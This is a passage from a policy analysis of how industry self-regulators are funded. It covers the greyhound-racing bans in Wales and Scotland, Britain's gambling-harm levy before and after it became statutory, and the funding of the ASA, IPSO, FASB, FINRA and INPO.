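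By 2026 prominent charities and campaigners wanted a ban on greyhound racing, which no levy could provide. The Cut the Chase coalition, which campaigned for a ban in Wales, called racing "inherently dangerous" for the dogs. *MSPs back ‘meaningless’ Scottish greyhound race ban plan* (Webb, 2026) reports a similar argument from Scotland's agriculture minister, Jim Fairlie, who said that racing on oval tracks carried a significant risk that other measures could not eliminate. If he is right, better funding could reduce injuries but would not answer the objection. GBGB rejects this and says its dogs have better protection than pets do. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about how much risk to a dog is acceptable for entertainment, and a larger budget would settle only some of the questions about evidence.

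The Welsh parliament, the Senedd, voted 39 to 10 in March 2026 to ban greyhound racing, according to Racing Post's *Greyhound authority vows to continue fight after Welsh government votes to ban*. The ban will take effect on a date between April 2027 and April 2030. GBGB had argued in court that ministers should have consulted properly before introducing the bill. Nation.Cymru's *Legal challenge to block ban on greyhound racing in Wales fails* reports that the judges found no such duty, and in April GBGB failed to get permission to appeal.

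The Scottish parliament passed its own ban a day after the Senedd, by 70 votes to 27. The ban has little immediate effect because Scotland's last track had closed the year before. England has all the other licensed tracks. The UK government says it has no plans for a ban there, according to Racing Post's *Scottish MPs vote for greyhound racing ban*.

Bookmakers will lose little from these bans, since Wales has only one track, Valley, and they can offer bets on English races instead. Valley has much more at stake. It joined the regulated sport in 2023 and, according to GBGB, had invested around £2m in its track, kennels and veterinary facilities. Mansfield (2026), in *Greyhound rescue charity calls for earliest possible end to racing in Wales*, reported that a rescue charity urged the Welsh government in September 2026 to choose the earliest possible date for the ban. Valley was still racing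 in early October, when two Reform members of the Senedd spent an evening there. One of them wants to reverse the ban, according to Price (2026) in *Reform MSs enjoy 'fabulous evening' at greyhound racing track amid RSPCA criticism*.

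## The gambling-harm levy in Britain before and after it became compulsory

While GBGB was campaigning for a statutory levy on greyhound betting, the government imposed one on almost the whole British gambling industry to address gambling harm, which includes addiction, debt and suicide. Since April 2025, licensed operators have had to pay towards research, prevention and treatment. Before that, they chose how much to give.

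The regulator here, the Gambling Commission, is a public body, unlike GBGB. According to the National Audit Office's *Gambling regulation* (2020), the Commission licensed the operators, and independent charities used the operators' money to provide specialist treatment and most research. The case is therefore evidence about how to fund safety work and keep the recipients of the money independent, but not about whether an industry can regulate itself.

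### A duty to pay, but no minimum

Under the old system, an operator's licence required it to make "an annual financial contribution" to one or more approved organisations, but the Commission had no legal power to set the amount. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment, research and public campaigns. GambleAware asked for 0.1% of an operator's gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings), or at least £250 from firms with a yield below £250,000.

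An operator with a yield of £100m would owe £100,000 by this formula, but could satisfy its licence by giving a penny. The Herald's *Betting firms taking mickey charity donations says GambleAware chief* mentions an accusation that one company did so. The charity's chairwoman, Kate Lampard, called some firms "fare dodgers" and considered naming them. The levy was thus voluntary in practice, because a firm had to pay something but didn't have to follow the formula.

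Parliament had prepared for the possibility that this would fail. The House of Lords Select Committee on the Social and Economic Impact of the Gambling Industry, in *Gambling Harm* (2020), traced the idea of a reserve power to the Budd report, a review of gambling law. The review recommended a voluntary trust, and a power to impose a levy if the trust failed. The Gambling Act 2005 included the power but not the trust. From 2007, ministers could make payment compulsory through regulations, without another Act, but for many years they declined to do so.

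### Who paid, and how much

In 2018/19, 64% of active operators contributed, according to the Advisory Board for Safer Gambling's *Advice to the Gambling Commission on a statutory levy*. The figure is approximate because it counts every company in a group as a payer if one of them paid, and leaves out firms whose trade body paid for them.

The board also found that ten companies gave 63% of GambleAware's donations in 2019/20. Seven donations in ten were below £1,000, and the median was £250. Small firms owed very little, so small donations don't prove free-riding, though the board took these figures as a sign of it. When the government later considered exempting small operators from the statutory levy, it found that even a threshold of £100,000 in yield would exempt about 80% of licensees. At 0.1% of yield, a firm below that threshold would owe less than £100, so one that gave £250 was paying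 more than its share. The 36% of operators that apparently gave nothing are better evidence of free-riding, as are donations well below the £250 minimum. Some were as low as £7 in the first half of 2021/22, according to UK Fundraising's *GambleAware received donations & pledges totalling £10.6m in first half*.

The largest firms began to pay much more after 2019. In March of that year the gambling minister, Mims Davies, refused to rule out a compulsory levy if the industry raised less than £10m a year. In April the Commission's chairman said the voluntary system wasn't working, and moments later the minister announced there would be no compulsory levy. Even so, the five biggest operators wrote to the government in June and offered to raise their contributions in steps from 0.1% of yield to 1%. The Lords Select Committee suspected that they had sensed "which way the wind was blowing". The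 Secretary of State, Jeremy Wright, accepted the offer and argued that it would bring in money sooner than a law could. He reserved the right to impose a levy if the firms didn't pay what they had offered.

The five firms accounted for about half of the British commercial gambling industry, and a merger soon reduced them to four. The table shows how GambleAware's income changed. It combines the board's figure for 2018/19 with figures from SBC News' *GambleAware lauds Big Four donations but decries inconsistent approach* (2022), GambleAware's *2022/23 Supporters* and SBC News' *GambleAware receives £49.5m in voluntary donations in 2023/24* (2024).

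| Year | Total | Four largest firms | All other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | £9.6m | – | – |
| 2021/22 | £34.7m | £30.9m | £3.8m |
| 2022/23 | £46.6m | £43.5m | £3.1m |
| 2023/24 | £49.5m | £46.6m | £2.9m |

By the last of these years, four firms were providing 94% of the money. Theory predicts this sort of imbalance under a strong legislative threat. The other donors gave less each year. They may have felt less need to pay once the large firms were paying so much, but they may also have switched to other charities or lost business.

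GambleAware lost far more income by requesting a low rate than it lost to free-riders. Its £10m target was meant to be 0.1% of the industry's yield, which implies a total yield of about £10bn. If firms outside the pledge earned half of that, their share of the target was about £5m. They gave £2.9m in 2023/24, so full payment would have raised roughly £2m more. At the large firms' rate of 1%, they would have paid about £50m.

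### Money that came late, or with instructions

An operator could meet its licence condition with one payment at any time in a 12-month period, and many of the large payments came near the end. GambleAware had received £16m nine months into 2021/22, according to SBC News' *GambleAware £16m industry donations list led by bet365* (2022). More than half of the year's £34.7m therefore arrived in the last three months. The pattern was similar two years later, when GambleAware's *2023/24 Supporters* recorded £22.2m in donations and pledges by the end of December. GambleAware's *2024/25 Supporters* lists only £294,723 for April to June 2024.

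GambleAware had to commit funding before it knew what it would receive, because treatment services have to pay their staff every month. Four firms gave an average of £11.7m each, so if one had decided in March not to give, GambleAware could have lost almost a quarter of the year's income with little warning. According to the Advisory Board for Safer Gambling, GambleAware might not have been able to continue funding established projects during the pandemic in 2020 if the Commission had not intervened.

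The large firms also moved money between recipients. In December 2019 Lord Chadlington announced that a new charity would spend an estimated £60m from them on gambling harm. Six months later their trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, said they would instead give £100m through GambleAware. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling's *Progress Report on the National Strategy to Reduce Gambling Harms* (2020) noted that none of the new money had yet arrived, and that neither announcement mentioned the national strategy it was supposed to support. InterGame's *Gambling charity may lose donations*, citing the Guardian, later reported that the four firms planned to direct a quarter of their contributions to projects they chose themselves.

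The pledge was also mainly for treatment, and the board was disappointed that the firms hadn't mentioned prevention. Operators have a reason to prefer treatment, which helps people after they have lost their money, whereas prevention might restrict the operators' most profitable games. Funding treatment may have suited the firms, but it was also needed. The board estimated that fewer than 3% of Britain's 340,000 high-risk problem gamblers received treatment in 2017, compared with about 18% of people with alcohol addictions in England.

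### Was GambleAware independent?

In March 2024 two campaigners, Annie Ashton and Will Prochaska, complained about GambleAware to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities. Ashton's husband had taken his own life because of gambling. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, supported them.

Good Law Project's main criticism in *Breaking out of the gambling industry's lethal frame* (2024) was that GambleAware had adopted the industry's view of gambling as healthy and inevitable, and of harm as something to prevent by teaching individuals to gamble responsibly. A charity with this view would have little to say about whether the products themselves were dangerous. The group added that the NHS and many academics had refused GambleAware's money.

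Critics of the voluntary system also worried about the industry's role in funding research. Researchers who refused its money had few other options, because public funders had largely ignored gambling. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling counted 22 gambling studies that the national research councils had funded since 2006, compared with 540 on alcohol. GambleAware accepted part of the criticism. In 2019 it told the Lords committee that it intended to commission less research and eventually limit it to evaluations of its own services.

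GambleAware responded to the charge of influence by saying that the complaint relied on misleading and outdated information, and that its governance and commissioning rules kept the industry out of its decisions. It took advice from a council of people with experience of gambling harm. It also published what each donor gave, which the greyhound fund does not do.

The Charity Commission closed its case on GambleAware in July 2024. It was satisfied that the trustees had taken appropriate steps to protect the charity's independence, and that relying on industry money did not affect decisions about its activities. GambleAware emphasised that the Commission had not criticised it or made findings against it, but Civil Society's *Charity regulator assured of GambleAware's independence and closes case* (2024) reports that the Commission also gave the trustees advice. The Good Law Project was not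 reassured, and pointed out that NHS gambling clinics had refused GambleAware's money since 2022.

The finding is good evidence that operators weren't telling GambleAware what to do, but weaker evidence on the campaigners' main charge. Trustees can follow every rule on conflicts of interest and still sincerely prefer an approach their donors are comfortable with. Donors don't need to influence such a charity, because they can choose to fund it over one whose views suit them less. Statistical tests of funding bias can't easily detect this kind of selection either.

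GambleAware had long called for a statutory levy, and its chief executive, Zoë Osmond, welcomed one even when the government was proposing to transfer the charity's commissioning role to public bodies. This is some evidence of its independence, since a charity that cared only about pleasing its donors or about its own survival would have had reason to object. But doubts about its independence could do harm even if they were mistaken, because a clinic that turned down money it believed was tainted couldn't use that money to treat patients.

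### The levy since April 2025

Ministers had objected to using their reserve power, partly because they thought it odd for a regulator to commission health services and feared that a tax with a fixed purpose would raise too much or too little. The Lords Select Committee replied that the regulator could pass the money to another body, and that Parliament had funded horse racing through such a levy since 1961. In April 2023 the Gambling Commission itself advised the government to end voluntary funding, and the government agreed. The regulations that made the levy compulsory came into force on 6 April 2025, almost 20 years after the Gambling Act became law.

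*The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) set these rates:

| Rate | Type of licence |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | Online casinos, bingo and general betting; most online betting intermediaries, such as exchanges; gambling software |
| 0.5% | Casinos and betting shops; other betting intermediaries |
| 0.2% | Bingo halls; adult gaming centres; bookmakers at racecourses and greyhound tracks |
| 0.1% | Family entertainment centres; gaming machine suppliers; pool betting; lotteries |

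The levy is still based on yield for most licences, while lotteries pay on what remains after prizes and good causes. Licensees that would owe £10 or less pay nothing, and the National Lottery is exempt. An online casino with a yield of £100m now owes £1.1m, 11 times what GambleAware used to request. A chain of betting shops with the same yield owes £500,000.

The government chose higher rates for online gambling partly because problem gambling is more common with some online products, and partly because shops and casinos cost more to run. New Zealand links its rates to harm more directly, basing them partly on how many people seek help for problems with each kind of gambling.

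The government first proposed that Britain's four largest gambling firms should keep paying 1% while everyone else increased their payments over three years. The firms objected that this would punish them for having volunteered, and the government eventually agreed and dropped the proposal, according to *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024). In any voluntary scheme that may later become law, firms have a reason not to pay early if they expect the law to charge early payers more than their rivals.

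Under the final rates, a large firm with many shops might even save money. Suppose it has a yield of £1bn online and £500m in shops. The voluntary 1% would have cost it £15m, but the levy costs £11m on the online business and £2.5m on the shops, a total of £13.5m. (This ignores any separate charges on its software and machine licences.)

The Gambling Commission sends invoices on 1 September and operators must pay before 1 October. If an operator doesn't pay, the Commission must revoke its licence unless it thinks an administrative error caused the failure. A firm can therefore no longer threaten to stop paying unless it is willing to stop offering licensed gambling in Britain. Donations to charities don't count towards the bill, so a firm also can't choose where the money goes.

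The government divides the money as follows, according to its guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*:

| Purpose | Share | Who commissions the work |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 20% | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public funder, with a small part for the Gambling Commission |
| Prevention | 30% | The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities in England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
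| Treatment | 50% | NHS England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments |

These bodies depend on ministers for their share, not on a gambling company's goodwill. The regulations set what firms pay but not how the money is divided, so a future government could change the split without asking Parliament to amend them. Spending must also follow a strategic direction from the government, which has its own interest in the industry's success.

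### How much of the increase came from compulsion?

The compulsory levy raised just under £120m in its first year, subject to final checks, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament (Murray, 2025, *Tuesday 2nd December 2025*). The government had expected £90m to £100m. About 83% of the income came from online and other remote licences (Murray, 2025, *Gambling*).

The £120m total may be too high. In September 2025 the Gambling Commission billed operators for customers abroad as well as in Britain. It later decided that only business with customers in Britain counted, and promised refunds by the end of February 2026 (Gambling Commission, *Statutory Gambling Levy*, 2025). If the £120m included any payments due to be refunded, the levy raised less than the minister announced.

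GambleAware and GamCare, another charity, together received about £53m in 2023/24, according to SBC News' *GambleAware publishes first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change* (2024). The compulsory levy raised more than twice as much. If the four largest firms paid about what they had paid before, the other operators must have paid more than £70m. They gave GambleAware £2.9m in the last full year of available figures before the change.

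Compulsion was only partly responsible for this. The law made everybody pay, but it also raised the rate for an online firm outside the big four from a requested 0.1% to 1.1%. Without the higher rate, universal payment would have added only a few million pounds. But it is hard to see how GambleAware could have persuaded hundreds of reluctant firms to pay 11 times as much without a legal requirement.

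The size of the increase also depends on the starting year. The levy raised about 12 times what GambleAware received in 2018/19, but only 2.4 times what it received in 2023/24. Receipts in 2023/24 are a poor guide to a purely voluntary system, because the largest firms had made their pledge while the government held a reserve power over them, and by then a law was on its way. Using 2018/19 overstates the effect of compulsion, because the threat of it had already produced some of the increase.

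### What the change cost

GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026. The charities it had funded needed new backers for work that included treatment, training and public campaigns, and the regulations did not guarantee them a share of the levy.

Many people had expected this. Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review* reported fears that groups with decades of experience would lose their funding, and some respondents to the government's consultation worried that UKRI would exclude research by charities and grassroots organisations. In PoliticsHome's *BGC members donate record £172.5 million*, the Betting and Gaming Council urged the government to protect existing charities. The council had an interest in preserving organisations that its members had chosen to support, but that doesn't make the concern unfounded, because a new commissioner can be more independent than the old one and still know less about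 which services work.

The timetable made the change harder. Operators' duty to contribute under their licences ended on 31 March 2025, but they had until the end of September to pay the levy, so for six months no rule required them to pay anything. In December 2025, when GambleAware had little more than three months left, the government was still reporting that commissioners had "started to communicate how funding will flow across the system". A fund that replaces a voluntary levy could avoid this gap by collecting its first payments before the old ones stop, though firms would object to paying twice.

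More money and cleaner commissioning may not reduce harm, and it will be hard to tell whether they have. The government admits that the evidence is too limited to estimate precisely how much a particular project will reduce harm. The levy also began while the government and the Gambling Commission were introducing other protections for gamblers, so those could explain a fall in problem gambling. There is no obvious comparison group, because the levy started everywhere in Great Britain on the same day and Northern Ireland has its own gambling laws.

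Even the number of people in treatment will be hard to interpret. If it doubled, the NHS might be reaching people who previously couldn't get help, or gambling might be harming more people. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need regular surveys of gambling harm that used the same questions before and after April 2025, along with records of who sought help and who was turned away. The government has promised to publish an annual report on the levy and to complete its first formal review by 2030.

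## How other self-regulators are funded: advertising, the press, accounting, brokers and nuclear power

Britain now makes gambling companies pay by threatening to take away their licences. Other industries collect from nearly all their firms in other ways, some without a law.

### An advertising levy that hides who has paid

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) polices British advertisements against codes that the industry writes. A company that spends £1,000 on a poster campaign pays a £1 levy to fund the system, at a rate of 0.1% that dates from the 1970s. The media agency that books the posters adds the levy to its invoice and passes the money each quarter to the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof). A sister board, Basbof, receives the levy on television and radio advertising. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, neither the boards nor the ASA know which advertisers have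 paid.

This blind collection weakens a firm's threat to stop paying, because the regulator can't fear losing a particular firm's money if it doesn't know whether the firm pays. Suppose an advertiser spends £50m a year and so contributes £50,000. The ASA rules against one of its advertisements, and the company tells its agency to drop the levy. The ASA's income falls by about 0.4%, but it can't tell whether a company has withdrawn or advertising spending has fallen. The company could announce that it had stopped paying, but that would publicise the ruling and make the company look petty.

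The drawback is that Asbof can't do much about free-riders because, unlike the greyhound fund, it doesn't know who they are. It relies instead on the levy appearing on invoices automatically, so an advertiser that doesn't want to pay has to object to a very small charge. The levy on advertising mail, which is 0.2%, works in a similar way. Royal Mail collects it from wholesale customers, and those that want their money back must claim it from Asbof's treasurer (Royal Mail, *ASBOF has changed address*, 2020), so Asbof presumably knows which of them have asked for refunds.

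An advertiser that refuses to pay saves the 0.1% levy but gains nothing else, because the ASA applies the codes to payers and non-payers alike. For broadcast advertising, the communications regulator, Ofcom, leaves the daily work to the ASA but can step in if the ASA fails. Ofcom's *Renewing the co-regulatory arrangements for broadcast, on demand and video-sharing platform advertising* (2024) extended the arrangement to October 2034. One of its conditions was "sufficiently independent funding and budget control", according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom renews co-regulatory arrangements with ASA* (2024).

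The method has spread, but not far. The *SRO Funding Overview* (2018) from ICAS, the international association of advertising self-regulators, lists six countries with a levy, which media agencies usually collect.

### What the agencies don't see

Agencies can collect the levy only from advertisers who use them. A plumber who buys £500 of search advertising directly from Google gets no agency invoice, so nobody charges him the 50p levy.

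Asbof has tried several times to catch up with advertising's move online. It extended the levy to internet advertising in August 2004, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, and agencies began to apply it to paid search in 2010–11. Since 2016, some of Google's direct customers have been able to pay through a special website. But they have to seek it out and choose to pay, whereas the rest of the levy works because advertisers pay by default.

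A large amount of advertising spending escapes the levy. Total advertising spending in Britain reached £46.7bn in 2025, according to *Google, Meta and Amazon took two thirds of £46bn UK 2025 adspend* (Ponsford, 2026). A 0.1% levy on all of it would raise £46.7m. The ASA's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) shows that Asbof and Basbof supplied £11.1m, which is what the levy would raise on about £11bn of spending. Offline advertising is worth almost the same amount, £11.7bn, since around 75% of spending is online. The comparison is rough because the £11.1m includes direct contributions from online platforms and money from the higher rate on mail, and the boards may not pass on everything they collect. Even so, most online spending evidently contributes little. If every advertiser paid, a rate of about 0.027% would cover the ASA's income of £12.6m.

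The platforms have filled part of the gap with their own money. Google began contributing in 2020 through a European association of advertising regulators, and Meta and TikTok have paid Asbof directly since 2021. The ASA received £1.03m from platforms through the European association in 2025. It still spent slightly more than its total income that year, as it had in the two previous years.

In March 2026 Asbof set up a taskforce to design a new funding model. Google and Meta support the taskforce and have provided extra money until it finishes, according to Decision Marketing's *Tech giants cough up as ASA seeks funding overhaul*. Woodford, who heads the industry's trade association, calls this money "substantial" in *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry* but gives no figure. Woodford wants a permanent model that would sustain the ASA for ten years, with funding that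 rises with inflation. More About Advertising's *Poachers turn gamekeepers?* (2026) was more critical, calling the two companies the regulator's "temporary ad police officer paymaster".

The article has a point, because the ASA knows who makes these contributions. It names Google, Meta and TikTok as payers on its website and would notice if one of them stopped. It is also looking more closely at how platforms behave. Its chief executive, Guy Parker, expected to complete a set of principles for them later in 2026, according to Mondaq's *What We Learned From The ASA’s Guy Parker In Our GALA Keynote* (2026). The ASA would therefore be monitoring the platforms' commitments while relying on their money to help balance its budget.

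Asbof would prefer to persuade the platforms to add the levy to their direct customers' bills, as agencies do. This would make the charge automatic again and spread the cost over many small payers. But it would also give the platforms power over the ASA's funding. Even if the ASA didn't know which small advertisers had paid, it would know that Google could stop collecting the levy. Press Gazette estimates Google's British advertising income at £21.5bn, so a 0.1% levy on all of it would raise £21.5m, nearly twice what Asbof and Basbof supplied in 2025.

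### The newspapers' version

British newspapers modelled the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), their self-regulator from 1991, on the advertising industry's design. They set up the PCC and a separate fund, the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF), after a government review gave them 18 months to prove that self-regulation could work.

The Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into the press held after journalists were found to have hacked people's phones, examined the arrangement closely. According to the inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press*, national newspapers provided 54% of the levy, regional papers 39% and magazines 7%. A trade association calculated each national publisher's share from the newsprint it used and the number of titles it owned. The association didn't tell PressBoF who paid what, because people there might have links with individual publishers.

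The secrecy was much less useful than in advertising, because a newspaper that stopped paying also escaped the rules. Northern & Shell, which owned the Express and Star newspapers, left in January 2011 by refusing to contribute, according to the Leveson Inquiry. Its papers then had no regulator, although the editor of the Star testified that staff still followed the code.

Baroness Buscombe, who chaired the PCC from 2009 to 2011, told the inquiry that two other papers, the Daily Mirror and the Financial Times, had threatened to leave after the PCC ruled against them. She thought such reactions were rare, but accepted that the balance of power might be wrong. Her evidence is unusually valuable because such threats seldom become public.

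Hiding individual payments also didn't limit the power that publishers had as a group. PressBoF appointed the PCC's chair on whatever terms it liked, and could revoke the appointment. Its 2011 advertisement for the job said candidates should be "committed to the principles of self-regulation". The PCC needed PressBoF's approval to change its role, and the committee of editors that wrote its code was part of PressBoF. Lord Black, PressBoF's chairman, insisted that it had no control over how the PCC dealt with complaints. That may well be true, but PressBoF could still influence those decisions through the chair it appointed and the code its committee wrote.

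The Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press* found that the industry had dominated the Press Complaints Commission, partly through the Press Standards Board of Finance's role in appointments, and that the Commission had never had enough money to be a credible regulator. Publishers proposed a replacement with stronger powers, but Lord Justice Leveson rejected it, partly because a new industry funding body would have had sole discretion over the regulator's money.

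### IPSO and the Regulatory Funding Company

In 2014, most publishers set up their own regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). The Regulatory Funding Company (RFC) collects IPSO's funding from them, using a formula based on each publisher's readership and turnover.

At first the RFC also wrote the guidance on the size of IPSO's fines and set the pay of IPSO's directors. IPSO negotiated changes to these and other rules, which publishers had to vote on. Ponsford (2016), in *Press regulator IPSO claims ‘enhanced powers’ after members approve rule changes*, reported that the changes gave IPSO's board the power to write the guidance, in consultation with the RFC, and let IPSO open an investigation without a complaint. IPSO announced the changes along with £10m of funding over four years. Its chairman, Sir Alan Moses, said the changes had proved wrong the critics who expected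 publishers to block reform. The campaign group Hacked Off called them a "damp-squib" because publishers still controlled the rulebook.

Sir Joseph Pilling, a former senior civil servant, reviewed IPSO later that year. He recommended that the RFC's constitution require it to agree IPSO's budget for five years at a time, according to the News Media Association's *External Review Finds IPSO Stands Up To Scrutiny* (2016). Hacked Off called the review a "whitewash" in a statement published by Inforrm (2016), saying it had not examined the RFC, "the real power behind IPSO".

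The RFC began to agree five-year budgets but did not write the obligation to do so into its constitution. The budgets were also less secure than their five-year term suggests. In November 2022, when British consumer prices were rising by more than 10% a year, IPSO's board had to discuss the next year's funding with the RFC and agreed to a 5% increase, according to minutes from IPSO (2022).

A second review, by another former civil servant, Sir Bill Jeffrey, was broadly favourable. The Transparency Project, a legal education charity, reports that he found IPSO's handling of complaints fair and none of its decisions unreasonable. But he found that the industry's decisive say over the regulations, along with its ownership of the editors' code, placed "significant constraints on IPSO's independence". He repeated Pilling's recommendation on budgets, and criticised IPSO for leaving the source of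 its funding out of its annual report.

IPSO's chief executive, Charlotte Dewar, replied that the review had found it "operating independently", according to IPSO. Her summary is compatible with Jeffrey's criticism, because IPSO can decide each case honestly under rules that its members had the final say over. Lord Black defended the PCC in much the same way.

The rules have led to little punishment. IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1m, but only after a "standards investigation" into serious and systematic failings. Tobitt (2023) reported in *Nearly ten years on IPSO looks unlikely to launch standards investigation* that IPSO had never held one, and that Jeffrey thought the chance of one was "remote". Money may be part of the explanation. IPSO's 2016 deal was worth an average of £2.5m a year, so a £250,000 investigation would have used a tenth of its annual budget. If it needed more, it would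 have had to ask a company run by publishers, possibly including the one under investigation.

IPSO's next funding settlement, which it announced on its tenth anniversary, partly addresses this. It protects IPSO's income against inflation for five years and lets it ask for extra money for exceptional costs, according to The Independent. IPSO also published the terms, according to InPublishing, in line with Jeffrey's call for transparency. Whether the settlement makes investigations more likely will depend on how easily the RFC can refuse a request. IPSO also needed publishers to agree to a change that let it concentrate on the most important complaints, so the settlement has not changed who controls the rules.

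The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) concludes that IPSO is still "a de facto trade body rather than a regulator". The panel isn't neutral, because it runs the official recognition scheme that IPSO has declined to join, but its criticism of weak sanctions is consistent with Jeffrey's finding on investigations. Publishers can also still decline to join any outside regulator and handle complaints themselves, as the Guardian and the Financial Times do.

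### Accounting standards after Enron

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting rules for American companies and leaves enforcement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Until 2002 FASB depended partly on selling publications and partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, many of which had strong views on what its rules should be.

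Congress ended the contributions after the energy company Enron, which had used misleading accounts to hide its debts, collapsed in 2001. Legislators wanted to know why accounting rules had been so easy to exploit, and it was awkward that the rule-writers relied on contributions from the people who had to follow the rules. Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore created a compulsory annual fee.

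Companies with publicly traded shares pay in proportion to their market value. A company that accounts for 1% of the total value of all the paying companies owes 1% of the fee, even if it disagrees with FASB's decisions. The SEC reviews the fee each year, but Congress doesn't have to vote on it. FASB can still earn money by selling publications, unless the SEC thinks this threatens FASB's independence. The law was thus meant to protect FASB's budget from control by politicians as well as companies.

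Companies could still influence FASB through Congress. The longest dispute was about share options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies should count options as a cost, which would have reduced many technology companies' reported profits. The companies lobbied hard, the Senate passed a resolution against the proposal by 88 to 9, and FASB settled for requiring companies to disclose the cost in a note to their accounts.

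FASB tried again in 2004, when companies could no longer withhold contributions. The House voted 312 to 111 to block most of the new rule, but the Senate did not act and the rule took effect. Secure funding may have helped FASB persist, though the accounting scandals had also made it harder for politicians to side with companies.

FASB's compulsory fee protects it from firms that might stop paying, but not from a legislature that might take away its authority. During the financial crisis, banks complained that they had to value some assets at very low market prices. At a hearing in March 2009, members of Congress told FASB's chairman to change the rules quickly or Congress would do it. FASB relaxed them three weeks later.

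### Brokers who have to belong

FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, has no trouble getting its members to pay, because firms generally have to belong and it can suspend any that don't pay. Its main fees are a charge on each firm's gross revenue, a charge for each registered employee and a small charge on trades. It also charges for registering brokers and reviewing new investment offerings. Together these fees bring in more than $1bn a year.

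The SEC oversees FINRA. FINRA has to submit its rules and fee changes to the SEC, which can block them, and a broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC. Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. FINRA also keeps fines out of its normal operating budget, so that it has no reason to fine firms to pay its staff.

FINRA's formal protections from the firms that fund it are far stronger than IPSO's, but it has faced similar accusations of leniency. Several appear in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerage firms over investors. Whistleblowers have claimed that it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules.

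A hypothetical firm illustrates Bennett's argument. Complying properly would cost it $3m a year, and it expects a $5m fine once every five years if it doesn't, so breaking the rules saves it an average of $2m a year. To remove the incentive, FINRA would have to catch the firm more often or fine it at least $15m each time.

Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. The comparison is suggestive, but SLCG had only public information, and it advises law firms that bring or defend investment claims. FINRA's rule also gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by reducing its staff. If some firms dismissed their worst brokers to avoid it, the rule would have done some good even though no firm was restricted.

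If FINRA is too lenient, compulsory membership doesn't seem to have prevented it, possibly because a self-regulator has no need to be stricter than the government that oversees it. FINRA's standards may therefore be no stricter than the SEC's.

### Why every nuclear operator pays

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. INPO inspects plants, rates them and trains their managers. No law requires a company to join, but every operator of a commercial reactor in the United States is a member and pays dues.

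The operators had learned that an accident at one plant could close them all. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's liability insurance covers, the other operators must also help pay. The maximum is more than $150m for each reactor they own, so a company with ten reactors could owe over $1.5bn for an accident at another company's plant. Each operator therefore has good reason to pay for inspections of the others' plants.

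This alone wouldn't stop free-riding, since a company could leave and let the others pay for the inspections. Insurance makes leaving much harder. Federal rules require operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites after an accident, and most of this cover comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the operators own. NEIL requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets their premiums. A company that left INPO to save its dues couldn't meet the conditions of its licence unless it found another insurer willing to cover a nuclear plant.

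Unlike the factory owners in Gujarat, the insurer, NEIL, also has an interest in strict inspections, because it loses money if INPO gives a dangerous plant a good rating and the plant then has an accident. The operators own NEIL, so each has some reason to want honest ratings for the others, though perhaps not for itself.

INPO also puts personal pressure on chief executives. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years, and INPO discusses the ratings at a private meeting of the chief executives. The executive with the worst plant has to face peers who might have to pay for an accident there, most of whom run enough reactors to recognize an excuse.

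The system has failed at times. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner made too few changes. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's directors, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure was much more effective once the government had closed the plant.

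In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the problem in time. INPO keeps its ratings confidential so that plant staff will speak openly, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often its inspectors miss such problems.

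### What gets nearly everybody to pay

| Body | Who pays | Who collects | If a firm doesn't pay | Who controls the budget | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASA | Advertisers and some online platforms | Agencies and Royal Mail, for Asbof and Basbof | No penalty, and the rules still apply | The industry's funding boards | The levy misses most online advertising |
| IPSO | Member publishers | The RFC | It can leave and escape the rules | The RFC, under a five-year settlement | No standards investigation by 2023; some major papers outside |
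| FASB | Companies with publicly traded shares | FASB's side, under federal law | It breaks the law | FASB's parent foundation; the SEC reviews the fee | Gave way to Congress in 1994 and 2009 |
| FINRA | Brokerage firms | FINRA | Suspension from the business | FINRA's board; the SEC oversees fees | Accusations of low fines and leniency towards large firms |
| INPO | Nuclear operators | INPO | It risks losing its insurance | A board of industry executives | Slow results at Peach Bottom; missed the damage at Davis-Besse |

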